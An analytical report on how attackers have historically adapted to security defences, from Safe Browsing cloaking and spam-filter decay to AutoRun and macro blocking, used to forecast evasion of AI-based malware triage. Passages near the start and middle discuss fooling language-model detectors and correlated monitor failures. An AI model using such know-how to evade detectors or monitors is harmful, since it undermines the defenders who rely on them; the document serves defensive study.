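New exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, took a little longer to arrive. Of the 51 exploits the emulator could identify, the median one appeared on malicious pages 20 days after the flaw became public. Twelve appeared before the flaw was public. Google could see this only because the frozen detector could recognize exploits for flaws that nobody had announced when the pages were first stored. One old exploit, for a 2006 flaw, remained in most criminals' exploit kits throughout the study.

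The 20-day figure measures how quickly criminals take up a new opportunity, not how quickly they respond to a defence, but a published way to fool a language model would also be a new opportunity. If using it took no more work than adding an exploit to a kit, a reasonable first guess is that it might appear in attacks after a few weeks.

Attackers also wrapped their exploits in more and more code, apparently to defeat emulators and human analysts. In early 2007 the median malicious site made about 20 function calls (requests to run a piece of code) before its first exploit. The number reached about 7,000 in 2008 and 70,000 in December 2009. The complexity of harmless sites also grew, but only about tenfold. Some of the increase on malicious sites came from exploits that need many calls to work, so the history of a single exploit is better evidence of disguise. One exploit made a median of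 7 calls in March 2010, when it first appeared with little or no disguise, and 813 in July, when attackers were disguising it heavily.

The frozen detector found one site distributing fake antivirus software in January 2007 and 4,230 in September 2010. These sites trick people into installing malware themselves, so a virtual machine that only opens pages and waits can miss it. When Google programmed its virtual machines to click the mouse on such sites, they downloaded 40% more malware. Evading detection was probably not the main motive, because fake antivirus software also makes money directly. Even after this growth, social engineering of all kinds accounted for only about 2% of the sites that distributed malware.

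The clearest response to Safe Browsing itself was cloaking, in which a server sends malware to ordinary visitors and a harmless page to a scanner it recognises. Google discovered in 2008 that some malware domains were doing this to its scanners. By August 2009 more than 200,000 sites a month included content from cloaking domains, although one large campaign accounts for much of that peak. Safe Browsing had begun by mid-2006, so the first known attempt came after about two years and routine use after three or four. These lags resemble those for the early antivirus defences, but they are less certain than the other Safe Browsing results because the researchers counted cloaking in older pages using Google's list of cloaking domains, which improved over time.

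Looking back one year, the antivirus engines had initially missed about 40% of the sites they eventually flagged, and detected them only on rescoring. This happened even though Google updated the engines' signatures every two hours. Some of the new detections may have been false positives, but the gap is still large. Rajab and colleagues suggest that attackers may have been using antivirus products to test whether their attacks would be detected.

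### When detectors fail together

Rajab and colleagues concluded that none of the four methods was effective alone and that combining them found more malware. For example, of the sites that the virtual machine or the emulator flagged, both flagged 60.3%, only the virtual machine flagged 30.4%, and only the emulator flagged 9.3%.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many malicious sites both methods missed. For every 100 sites that at least one method found, the virtual machine caught 90.7, and the emulator caught 60.3 of those, or about 66%. If the two methods erred independently, the emulator would also have caught about 66% of all malicious sites. It caught 69.6 in all, so the total would be about 105, and both methods would have missed only about 5.

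The virtual machine, the emulator and the antivirus engines missed far more than the estimate of 5. In 2010, all three missed 48.5% of flagged sites, which only the reputation system caught. That share had been about 7% in 2007 and 2008 and 36.5% in 2009. The estimate was wrong because the emulator and the antivirus engines examined whatever the virtual machine had downloaded, so when a server sent Google a harmless page, all three examined that page.

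The reputation system used other evidence, including what a domain had done on other pages and whether it sent different content to Google than to addresses with no visible link to Google. It still relied on the other methods' detections to identify bad domains. For AI triage, this suggests that a second model reading the same file would add less protection than its accuracy implies, while a check on something the attacker does not supply might add more.

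### Spam filters and the techniques that outlived them

Spammers and spam filters adapt to each other much as malware writers and antivirus software do, and researchers can easily rerun old filters. SpamAssassin, a free filter, checks each message against several hundred rules, adds up the scores of the rules that match, and normally labels the message as spam if the total passes 5. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They switched off rules that depended on outside blacklists because they could not recreate the blacklists of earlier years.

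Each version of SpamAssassin did best on spam from the year before its release, except the oldest, which had no predecessor to compete with. The January 2007 version matched more rules than any other version on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Spammers appear to have adapted within a year. They had the means, because anyone could download SpamAssassin and test a draft on it.

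However, the drop probably overstates how quickly the filter failed. Developers write rules for whatever spam is common at the time, and some of those campaigns would have ended anyway. The measure is also relative, so a version can lose first place because a later one has better rules, even if the older version still catches the message.

After SpamAssassin added rules for individual techniques, some became much rarer and others did not. One kind of invalid message identifier fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines written entirely in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%, probably because one matching rule often adds too little to a message's score to get it blocked. A spammer who keeps the rest of the message clean therefore doesn't need to give up the technique.

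Pu and Webb tried to count these outcomes in 2006. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, reports that 48% of the 495 techniques in that study died out, 13% persisted and 39% followed no simple pattern. Irwin and Friedman repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and found that 51% of techniques died out, 31% persisted and 18% followed no simple pattern. The similar extinction rates may be partly luck, because Pu and Webb had not published their exact definitions. Irwin and Friedman made up their own, under which a technique that hardly ever appeared could also count as extinct. Neither set of percentages shows how long a technique took to disappear.

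Much spam did not adapt. About a fifth of the spam in 2010 belonged to a group that even old versions of SpamAssassin mostly caught. The Cascade virus similarly kept circulating long after scanners could detect it. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers used outdated software or still believed old tricks worked. They also found that SpamAssassin's developers mainly wrote rules for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. If the makers of AI triage tools set priorities similarly, an evasion could work for years because few attackers used it.

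### How quickly trained classifiers go out of date

Researchers can train a machine-learning detector on programs from one year and test it on programs from later years. Kan, McFadden and colleagues did this in *TESSERACT* (2024) with 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They counted an app as harmless if no engine on VirusTotal flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and they excluded apps flagged by one to three. They mainly tested Drebin, a well-known classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests.

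They scored Drebin by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Drebin scored 0.85 when it was tested on a random portion of the apps from all five years and trained on the rest. This is a common way to test a classifier, but it lets the model train on apps newer than some of those it is tested on. When Drebin was trained only on apps from 2014, its average score was 0.72 on apps from 2015, 0.51 on those from 2016, and 0.39 on those from both 2017 and 2018. A deep-learning version did about as badly over the four years. Drebin's precision averaged 0.75 over the whole test but its recall only 0.39, so most of its errors were missed malware, which gives a detector's owner little warning that it is getting worse.

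Even small amounts of retraining helped a great deal. Each policy in the table adds newly labelled apps to the training data every month. The partial policies add the apps for which the model's predictions were least certain.

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Apps labelled over four years | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 |
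| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 |

Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand. At that rate, the 1% policy would take about 25 days spread over four years and achieve almost half of the possible improvement, while labelling everything would take nearly seven years. A detector's age therefore matters less than how often its owner updates it, and a forecast that assumes detectors are never updated would be too pessimistic.

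Much of the decline in detectors' scores over time has a cause other than attackers adapting. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers on Android apps from 2013 and tested them on apps up to 2025, using 858,859 apps in total. Most of the models scored around 90% on apps from 2014 and around 40% on those from 2016 and 2017. On apps from 2018 to 2025, scores ranged from 29% to 48%, even when the models combined features from an app's files, its behaviour and the structure of its code.

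Kamol and colleagues then measured how much the features of malware and of harmless apps had changed since 2013, and found that the harmless apps had changed more. Android had changed and programmers had taken up new tools, so the old models would have struggled with the new apps even if no attacker had tried to evade them. These curves therefore overstate the speed of deliberate evasion, perhaps by a lot.

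The study also offers little support for the old hope that detectors would stay accurate longer if they relied on an app's behaviour instead of its files. On the apps from 2018 to 2025, models that used only behaviour scored between 25% and 33%, while those that used only features from the app's files scored between 28% and 36%. However, the behavioural features included domain names and file paths, which are easy to change, so models using better-chosen features might have lasted longer.

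Detectors for other kinds of file seem to age more slowly. In tests by Kan and colleagues, a Windows classifier trained on three months of data averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months, and a PDF classifier averaged 0.97 over ten weeks. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because ten weeks is short and a program counted as malware in the Windows data only if at least 40 engines flagged it, which leaves out many of the harder cases.

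More recent data from *EMBER2024* (2025), which covers Windows, Android, Linux and PDF files, suggest that the type of malware matters more than a few weeks of ageing. Baseline classifiers held up well over several weeks. Measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, on which a perfect detector scores 1, a classifier scored 0.90 on malware families missing from its training data, but only 0.57 on a "challenge set" of malware that is especially hard to detect. An average over all malware could therefore hide a serious weakness against the attackers who try hardest.

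Two studies suggest that AI agents may stay accurate longer than trained classifiers. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of agents that analyse Android apps without training on labelled examples. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021. Over the same years, the accuracy of a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 61.5%. *MARD* (2026) reports a similar advantage for its agents, but it puts the same conventional detector's accuracy at 71% on apps from 2021, so the size of the advantage depends on the details of the test.

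There are two reasons not to expect this stability in practice. A model built in the mid-2020s was probably trained on text about malware from 2021, so it has some of the same hindsight as Google's frozen detector. More importantly, hardly any authors of Android malware between 2017 and 2021 would have been trying to fool a language model. The results suggest that AI agents cope well with ordinary change in software, but provide almost no evidence of how they would cope with attackers who respond to them. Even in these favourable conditions, Moirae's recall fell to about 77% in 2021, because some malicious behaviour never started while the agents were monitoring.

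### How much malware checks for analysis

Hiding behaviour from an examiner is an old form of evasion. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) measured it directly in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* by running 183,340 Windows programs in a system that could recognise 53 published techniques for detecting or obstructing analysis. The system also fed false information to programs that would otherwise have noticed it, so they would keep running and reveal any further checks. The main sample contained 20,000 malicious programs for each year from 2016 to 2020.

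| Year | Share of malware using at least one technique |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 32.0% |
| 2017 | 32.0% |
| 2018 | 29.8% |
| 2019 | 35.8% |
| 2020 | 40.4% |

The share among harmless programs was 8.4%, so a few of the detections in malware may also be harmless. The researchers had already excluded four techniques because legitimate programs used them so often. But they could not count unpublished techniques, or checks that a program never reached during its five-minute run. The true share is probably higher than the table shows. The trend should be more reliable than the individual figures, because the same system tested every year's malware.

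Earlier estimates are too inconsistent to extend the series backwards. Maffia and colleagues list a 2008 study in which 40% of malware behaved less maliciously under observation, a 2009 study in which 0.03% contained checks aimed at one particular sandbox, and a 2012 study in which 81% used some technique against virtual machines. These studies used different samples and counted different things, so comparing two of them could suggest either a sharp rise or a sharp fall in evasion, depending on which two were chosen.

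Over the five-year series, the overall share changed slowly, but individual methods became much more or less common. The most common check for virtual machines in 2016 and 2017 had dropped out of the top 20 by 2020, and such checks became rarer overall. Maffia and colleagues suggest that companies had moved so many of their real servers onto virtual machines that malware that didn't run on them would lose victims. If so, attackers abandoned the technique because their targets had changed, even though it could still recognise many sandboxes. Techniques against debuggers, the tools analysts use to step through a program, became more common instead.

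Malware from state-backed and other targeted campaigns was no more likely than ordinary malware to use the known techniques. Only 29.6% of it did, slightly below the lowest yearly share in the table. These groups may rely more on private methods that the system could not recognise, or they may need fewer checks because they choose their victims in advance. In either case, counts of published techniques are a poor guide to what the most capable attackers do.

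By 2020, sandboxes had been widely used for more than a decade, and free examples of evasion techniques were easy to find. Yet about 60% of that year's malware used none of the techniques the study counted as evasive, presumably because many attackers could make money without them. If attackers respond similarly to AI triage, evasion could become a routine feature of their tools and still be absent from most of the malware defenders see.

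## What happened when a defence changed for everyone at once

The long-run studies cover years in which attackers, defenders and ordinary software were all changing, so they rarely show the effect of any single defence. But occasionally a large vendor changes a default setting for hundreds of millions of people within a few months, and anyone who counted attacks before and after can estimate the effect. Economists call this a natural experiment. The change wasn't made as a test, but it has a known date and sometimes a group of users whose settings stayed the same.

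Most of these changes took an ability away from attackers. A scanner only guesses whether an item is malicious, and an attacker can keep altering the item until the scanner guesses wrong. Altering a worm doesn't help if Windows has stopped running programs automatically from USB sticks. Defences that remove an ability may therefore last longer than defences that guess. Five cases bear on this hypothesis, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

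### AutoRun

AutoRun was a Windows feature that could start a program as soon as someone connected a drive. Worms copied themselves onto any USB stick attached to an infected computer, then used AutoRun to infect the next computer that read the stick. Windows 7, released in 2009, ignored AutoRun on everything except CDs and DVDs. Microsoft offered the same restriction to Windows XP and Vista users as an optional download that November, and began sending it through Windows Update in February 2011. More than 500 million computers installed it.

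The effect was fast and large. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May 2011, infections per scanned computer were 59% below their 2010 rate on XP and 74% below it on Vista. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the change than in the three months before. It puts infections in May at a little over 400,000, down from a peak of about 1.8 million in June 2010. The comparison with the peak may overstate the effect, since some of the fall could have come before February. But Microsoft found that detections of the malware families that abused AutoRun fell by between 62% and 82% from January to May 2011 alone.

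Microsoft was reporting on the success of its own update, so a comparison group is especially useful. Windows 7 provides one because it already had the restriction, so its infection rate should not have changed. Infections by Rimecud, a worm that relied heavily on AutoRun, fell by an average of 2.1 per 1,000 scans on the updated versions of XP and Vista, and by 0.1 on Windows 7. The update probably caused the difference, a fall of about 2 per 1,000 scans. The comparison is imperfect because Rimecud was presumably already rarer on Windows 7 and had less room to fall.

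The data have two other weaknesses. Most of the figures come from a removal tool that Microsoft distributes mainly through Windows Update, so they describe the computers most likely to have received the fix. Microsoft also could not tell how a given computer had caught a worm that spread in several ways, so it could count infections by worms that were able to use AutoRun, but not the infections that AutoRun caused.

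Some attackers moved to similar methods. In the second quarter of 2011 Microsoft saw a sharp rise in attacks on a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut files. It had released a fix the previous August, but several worm families that already spread by AutoRun or shortcuts had added the exploit. Conficker, the most famous AutoRun worm, had other ways to spread. Microsoft analysed three weeks of Conficker attacks after the AutoRun update and found that 60% used stolen or guessed login details and only 6% tried AutoRun. Its products still found Conficker infecting or attacking 1.7 million computers in the last quarter of 2011, about 100,000 more than in the quarter before.

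Attempts to use AutoRun also continued long after most of them had stopped working. Microsoft's third most common detection in the last quarter of 2012, on 3.6 million computers, was of the files that AutoRun worms leave on drives. The technique no longer worked on Windows 7 or 8, or on updated copies of XP and Vista, but Microsoft's antivirus products count an attempt whether or not it could succeed. iTnews' *Autorun malware infections spike* reports that Symantec's detections of one such worm rose from 8,000 to more than 14,000 in six days in November 2012. McAfee (2013) also reported a rise in AutoRun malware in early 2013. These reports show that the worms survived, probably on old or unpatched computers, but they do not show that attackers had found a way around the restriction.

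Microsoft left CDs and DVDs out of the change. Its *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* (2011) acknowledged that someone could write malware for discs, but said Microsoft had seen none and reasoned that people burn discs less often than they insert USB sticks. So a defence can leave a gap open if attackers would find it too inconvenient to use.

### Office macros

Macros, which are small programs inside Office documents, accounted for only 0.3% of the detections in Microsoft's analysis of common malware from early 2011. Ten years later they were one of the main ways to deliver malware by email. Vumetric's *No more macros?* (2023) cites figures from Proofpoint, an email-security company, which counted more than 700 campaigns in 2021 that used VBA macros, the usual kind, and almost as many that used XL4 macros, an older kind specific to Excel. The Microsoft and Proofpoint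 figures measure different things, but the use of macros in attacks clearly grew.

For years, Office showed a warning about macros but let users enable them with one click. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable XL4 macros by default, and in February 2022 that it would block VBA macros in files from the internet. The VBA change took effect from the end of April, with a brief pause in July. Users can still run a blocked macro, but it takes several more steps.

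Attackers began to move before the block took effect. Microsoft had to give businesses notice so that they could prepare, which also gave attackers notice. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) found that the use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, the number of campaigns using container files (archives and disk images) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. At least ten of the groups Proofpoint tracks had started using shortcuts since February 2022. Measured from deployment, as in the case histories, the adaptation lag was zero or negative.

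These counts are small enough for one group to distort them. Computer Weekly reports that Proofpoint saw just under 70 campaigns with VBA macros in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022. XL4 macros became more common in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active that month. Proofpoint also counts campaigns, not victims, and it sells protection against these campaigns.

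Later evidence from other companies supports the trend. Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023) reports that macros appeared in hardly any of the campaigns Proofpoint observed in nearly the first half of 2023. IBM found 93% less spam carrying documents with VBA macros in 2023 than a year earlier, and almost none after late March. Wixey's *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* describes the same move away from Office files in detections by Sophos. All three companies sell security products, but they have different customers and no obvious reason to credit Microsoft with a success it didn't have.

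No single technique replaced macros. Criminals tried archives, disk images, web pages that assemble malware in the victim's browser, and PDFs with links. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes a pattern in which one group takes up a new technique and several others are using it within weeks or months. This is close to the 20-day median Rajab and colleagues found for new exploits, although Proofpoint's estimate is much vaguer.

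The more lasting replacement may be deception that needs no macro. In ClickFix attacks, a fake error message or security check persuades people to run the attacker's code themselves. Macro attacks also depended on persuading someone to click, so in a sense attackers changed only what they asked people to do. BetaNews' *Malicious URLs overtake attachments as top email threat* reports a 400% rise in ClickFix campaigns in a year. According to Microsoft's *ACR Stealer* (2026), criminals were still using ClickFix successfully against businesses between April and June 2026.

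By then, many attackers who used email had stopped sending malware. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) found that malware made up only 4–6% of malicious email payloads in the second quarter of 2026, while 94–96% were designed to steal passwords. The macro block probably contributed to this, but so did the growing value of passwords as companies moved their files and email to online services.

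### Sender authentication

Email was designed without any check on who sent a message, so anyone could put a bank's address in the "from" line. Three later standards address this. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM attaches a digital signature that the receiving server can check. DMARC lets the owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails these checks.

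The standards did little good while most senders ignored them. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* says that an earlier requirement for some form of authentication had cut unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users by 75%. The same post announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, and Yahoo introduced similar ones. Senders who do not comply have their messages delayed or refused, and receive error codes that identify the requirement they failed.

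Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports the results Google released that October: 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same period, about 408 billion unauthenticated messages arrived in the earlier period and roughly 143 billion still got through in the later one. It is not clear which periods Google compared. AutoSPF says the change was from 2023 to 2024, but Google released the figures with more than two months of 2024 left, and tech360.tv counts the results from April. Google was describing the success of its own policy, and Valimail and AutoSPF both sell help with authentication.

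The bigger problem is that much of the drop in unauthenticated mail must have come from honest companies setting up authentication properly. Valimail observed 2.5 million domains adopting authentication or DMARC policies in the first sixty days of 2024, and few of those can have belonged to criminals. Google's figures therefore show that more senders can prove which domain they use, but not that Gmail users received less fraud.

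Criminals can also pass authentication checks by sending from a domain they control. On 1 June 2026 Microsoft observed a fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The senders impersonated executives and requested payment data or changes to salary accounts. Their messages passed the SPF and DKIM checks because they came from a properly configured domain that had no connection to the impersonated companies. Two weeks later, a campaign that delivered malware to employees at nearly 19,000 organisations also passed DKIM. The criminals had put false names in the part of the message that people read.

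Authentication still makes it much harder to forge a protected domain. Google's error codes identify exactly what went wrong, which would greatly help anyone trying to fool a content filter, but they don't help a criminal produce someone else's signature. Criminals can still send from a plausible-looking domain, which was always enough for many frauds.

### Memory-safe languages in Android

In C and C++, programmers manage a program's memory by hand, and a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data that should be out of reach. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory unsafety* once attributed more than 60% of Android's high-severity vulnerabilities to such mistakes. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them. Google increasingly wrote new code in these languages and fixed bugs in the old code, rather than rewriting the whole system.

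Google's shift to Rust took years to show results, unlike the other changes. According to The Hacker News' *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%*, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android vulnerabilities to 24% over six years. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. A share can fall just because other flaws become more common, so the absolute count is better evidence. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, a fall of at least 78%.

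Those numbers also give a rough estimate of Android's other flaws. If the shares and counts cover the same vulnerabilities, Android had about 70 other flaws in 2019 and, if the 2024 count of memory bugs was close to 50, about 150 in 2024. Researchers may have found more because they looked harder as memory bugs became scarce, but it would still be wrong to infer that Android had 78% fewer vulnerabilities overall.

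Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also reports that Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws for its size as Android's C and C++ code. The gap may narrow, because researchers have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code, but age alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

These figures count flaws rather than attacks, so they can't show whether phone users became safer or where attackers went. An attacker needs only one working route into a phone, and persuading the owner to grant permissions to a malicious app doesn't require a memory bug. Still, Google's gain has lasted and grown for six years, the longest follow-up in any of these cases.

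### Signing and allow-listing

Code signing attaches a digital signature to a program that lets a computer check who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. Allow-listing goes further by letting a computer run only approved programs. Both look like strong examples of removing an ability, because they shut out unknown software without judging what it does, but there seems to be no before-and-after count for either that is as good as the one for AutoRun. The iPhone is probably the largest system that relies on approved apps, but Apple has controlled which apps it runs since the App Store opened in 2008, so there is no earlier period to compare it with.

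Windows offers a weak substitute. The 64-bit versions of Vista and Windows 7 required signatures on drivers, while the 32-bit versions did not. In 2011, Microsoft found lower infection rates on the 64-bit versions, but it suggested that their users might be more technically skilled and pointed to another protection that only those versions had. We therefore can't tell from the infection rates how much the signature requirement contributed.

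The cases where code signing failed to stop attackers are clearer. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, carried valid signatures made with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In February 2013 the allow-listing company Bit9 disclosed that intruders had used one of its certificates to sign malware, which then reached at least three of its customers. Bit9 had not installed its product on some of its own computers. The ransomware gangs that switched off EDR often needed no stolen certificate, because they loaded a genuine, correctly signed driver that was flawed.

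In all these cases the signature check worked as designed. It confirmed that a trusted publisher's key had signed the file, but the decision to trust that key or driver was wrong. Vendors can revoke a stolen certificate once they know about it, but they are then maintaining a list of known threats again, as with Microsoft's driver blocklist.

### Other changes and displaced attacks

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed around the same time looks like an effect of the new defence. For example, in the months around the AutoRun update, the spam blocked by Microsoft's mail filter fell from 89.2 billion messages in July 2010 to 25 billion in June 2011. This was mainly because two large networks of infected computers that sent spam were shut down, one in August 2010 and one in March 2011. Anyone who used spam to measure the AutoRun update would have credited it with a large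 drop that it didn't cause.

In March 2026, Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools. By June, phishing linked to the service was 92% below its average for the second half of 2025. Disrupting one supplier can therefore move the counts as much as a change that affects every user. Tycoon2FA had not recovered by the end of June, which suggests that attackers do not always find an equally good substitute quickly.

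Displacement is harder to deal with because a company usually counts only the attacks its own products can detect. If a criminal gives up on email and telephones employees instead, the drop in attacks will look like a success in an email-security company's data. Microsoft runs both an email service and Teams, its workplace chat and calling system, so it can see some of this movement. By the end of June 2026, malicious calls on Teams had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. There is no evidence that the callers had previously sent macros, but a count of email attachments would miss them either way.

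A good comparison group is the best way to isolate the effect of a change, and only the AutoRun case has one. The macro block reached nearly everyone who used a current version of Office, and attackers had advance notice of it. For sender authentication, the ideal measure would compare money lost to fraud by customers of providers with and without the rules, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

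### Do removed abilities stay removed?

The table compares the cases on the points that matter for the hypothesis.

| Change | Published effect | How soon | What attackers used instead | Latest evidence on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRun restricted, February 2011 | Infections down 59% (XP) and 74% (Vista) | 3 months | Shortcut flaw, weak passwords | Technique still ineffective on updated systems in late 2012 |
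| Office macros blocked by default, 2022 | Macro attachments down about 66% | Began before enforcement | Containers, shortcuts, ClickFix | Macros almost absent from campaigns in 2023 |
| Gmail's bulk-sender rules, 2024 | Unauthenticated mail down 65% | Within 8 months | Authenticated domains of their own | Fraud that passes the checks common enough to reach 42,000 organisations in a day, June 2026 |
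| Memory-safe languages in Android | Memory-safety flaws down at least 78% | 5 years | Not known | Share still falling in 2025 |
| Signing and allow-listing | No good before-and-after count | Not known | Stolen certificates, flawed signed drivers | Not known |

The evidence supports the hypothesis well in the narrow sense. There is no sign that attackers brought macros back to anything like their former volume or regained AutoRun on updated computers, and Microsoft didn't have to update the AutoRun restriction every month. Defences that guess have become less effective much faster when left unchanged. Each version of SpamAssassin did best on the previous year's spam, and a classifier trained on Android apps from 2014 had lost much of its accuracy by 2016.

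However, generic decryption and reputation systems also lasted for many years, because companies kept adjusting them. The main difference is that a defence based on guesswork lasts only as long as someone keeps improving it, while removing an ability can work for years with little further effort.

The comparison is also unfair to defences that guess whether an item is harmful, because some of the apparent advantage of removing a feature comes from dealing with easier cases. Vendors can remove a feature only if honest users can manage without it. When The Register asked why Microsoft had not restricted AutoRun years earlier, the company's Jerry Bryant said it had first needed the industry to move to newer technology. Restricting macros took longer still, because many businesses depended on them. Nobody can block all attachments or all new programs, so scanners are left with the cases in which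 harmful and legitimate items look alike.

It also matters how completely a change removes an ability attackers rely on, although the removal doesn't have to be total. Determined users could still run macros after the macro block, but the extra steps made macros a poor choice for criminals. Signing and sender authentication did worse because somebody still had to decide whom to trust, and attackers exploited that decision by stealing a certificate or registering a respectable-looking domain. The same distinction applies to AI triage, where a fixed rule can stop a model from closing certain alerts, but the model's verdict is still a guess.

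Another limit of the hypothesis is that closing one route is only weak evidence of fewer victims overall. Conficker kept spreading by guessing passwords, and people who would once have enabled a macro can now fall for ClickFix. The change did make attackers' work harder. They had relied on one dependable method for years, but after 2022 they had to keep experimenting, and the less capable groups had to wait for others to find something worth copying.

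The available evidence also only weakly supports the word "outlast". The useful AutoRun figures stop less than two years after the update, and the direct counts of macro campaigns stop about a year after the block. Google's figures for sender authentication cover only the first months. Only the Android series is long enough to show a gain lasting more than five years, and it counts flaws that researchers found rather than attacks on people's phones.

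## Attacker effort: theory, economic models and court records

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no program can identify every virus without ever making a mistake, so antivirus software has to guess. The proofs concern only perfect detection. They don't establish how much work an attacker must do to find something a scanner gets wrong, which is the more useful question for a forecast because attackers have limited time and money.

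### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs, then showed that a perfect virus detector would contradict itself:

1. Suppose a detector exists that can examine any program and always say correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Someone writes a program that runs this detector on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the verdict is "virus", the program infects nothing. If the verdict is "not a virus", it infects other programs.
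3. Both verdicts are wrong, so the detector cannot exist.

Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same conclusion from Turing's proof that no general method can predict whether a program will finish. If an infection routine is added to the end of any harmless program, the combined program is a virus only if the harmless part finishes, so a perfect virus detector would be such a method. Neither argument depends on how the detector works, so both apply to language models as well as to scanners.

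Strictly, these proofs apply only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. On a real computer, one could in principle run a program until it finished or returned to an earlier state and began to loop. But even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so this method could take far too long to be practical.

In 2003 Spinellis, of the Athens University of Economics and Business, considered the easier task of recognising altered copies of one known virus of limited length. He proved that doing this reliably is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows how to find them quickly in every case.

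His proof uses an imaginary virus that carries a logical formula and a counter. Each new copy tries the next combination of true and false values in the formula and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. To tell whether the original virus could ever produce a copy marked "true", a detector would have to determine whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

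Spinellis then described an easy way around this result, which is for the scanner to ignore the mark and flag every program with the same structure. It would sometimes flag a program that the virus could never have produced, but few users would mind, and scanning time would grow only in proportion to the file's length. Cohen had also accepted that a detector could be useful if people tolerated some errors. He observed that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it, and that any particular scheme can be evaded by some virus.

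The proofs also don't cover defences that restrict a program instead of judging it. Evans sees no theoretical reason why software that watches a program and blocks its harmful actions couldn't be perfect, if someone can define "harmful" precisely enough. Microsoft's AutoRun restriction was a simple defence of this kind.

The main limitation of the proofs for forecasting is that they don't account for how much effort or money evasion takes, so they would hold whether evading a scanner took ten minutes or ten years.

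### Detection as a game with costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) added costs by treating detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier loses utility when it makes mistakes and sometimes when it collects information. The adversary gains utility when a malicious item gets through, but loses some for each change made to disguise it.

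They applied this to spam. Like SpamAssassin, their filter compared a total score with a threshold, but it scored each word by how much more common it was in spam than in legitimate mail. A spammer could lower the total by adding innocent-looking words, and would look for the cheapest set of changes that brought the total below the threshold. If those changes cost more than the message was worth, the spammer would not make them.

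Suppose getting a message through is worth 20 units to the spammer, each added word costs 1 unit, and the best available word lowers the score by half a point. The spammer can add at most 20 words, which remove 10 points, before the cost exceeds the gain. A message 12 points over the threshold would need 24 words, which cost more than getting it through is worth, so a filter can deter evasion even when evasion is possible.

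Dalvi and colleagues tested these ideas on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They assumed that blocking a legitimate message was ten times as bad as letting a spam message through, and allowed the simulated spammer about 20 changes per message.

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by a filter that expects disguise |
|---|---|---|
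| No disguise | 94 of 481 | Not reported |
| Adding words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

When a message looked legitimate, the second filter computed which spam messages a sensible spammer might have turned into it, and how likely those messages were. This restored almost all of the performance lost when spammers added words, without blocking any legitimate mail.

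These results overstate the defender's advantage, because the second filter was built using the spammer's costs and exact strategy, while the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, the version of the game in which spammers added words never reached a stable state. The filter began to treat the added words as signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. The filter then stopped treating those words as suspicious, and spammers started using them again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, both well above that of an ordinary filter.

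### The work-averse attacker

The spammer in this game decides whether to disguise one message, while a criminal who infects computers in bulk has the larger decision of when to invest in a new method of attack. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that attackers will not build a new attack while their existing ones work well enough.

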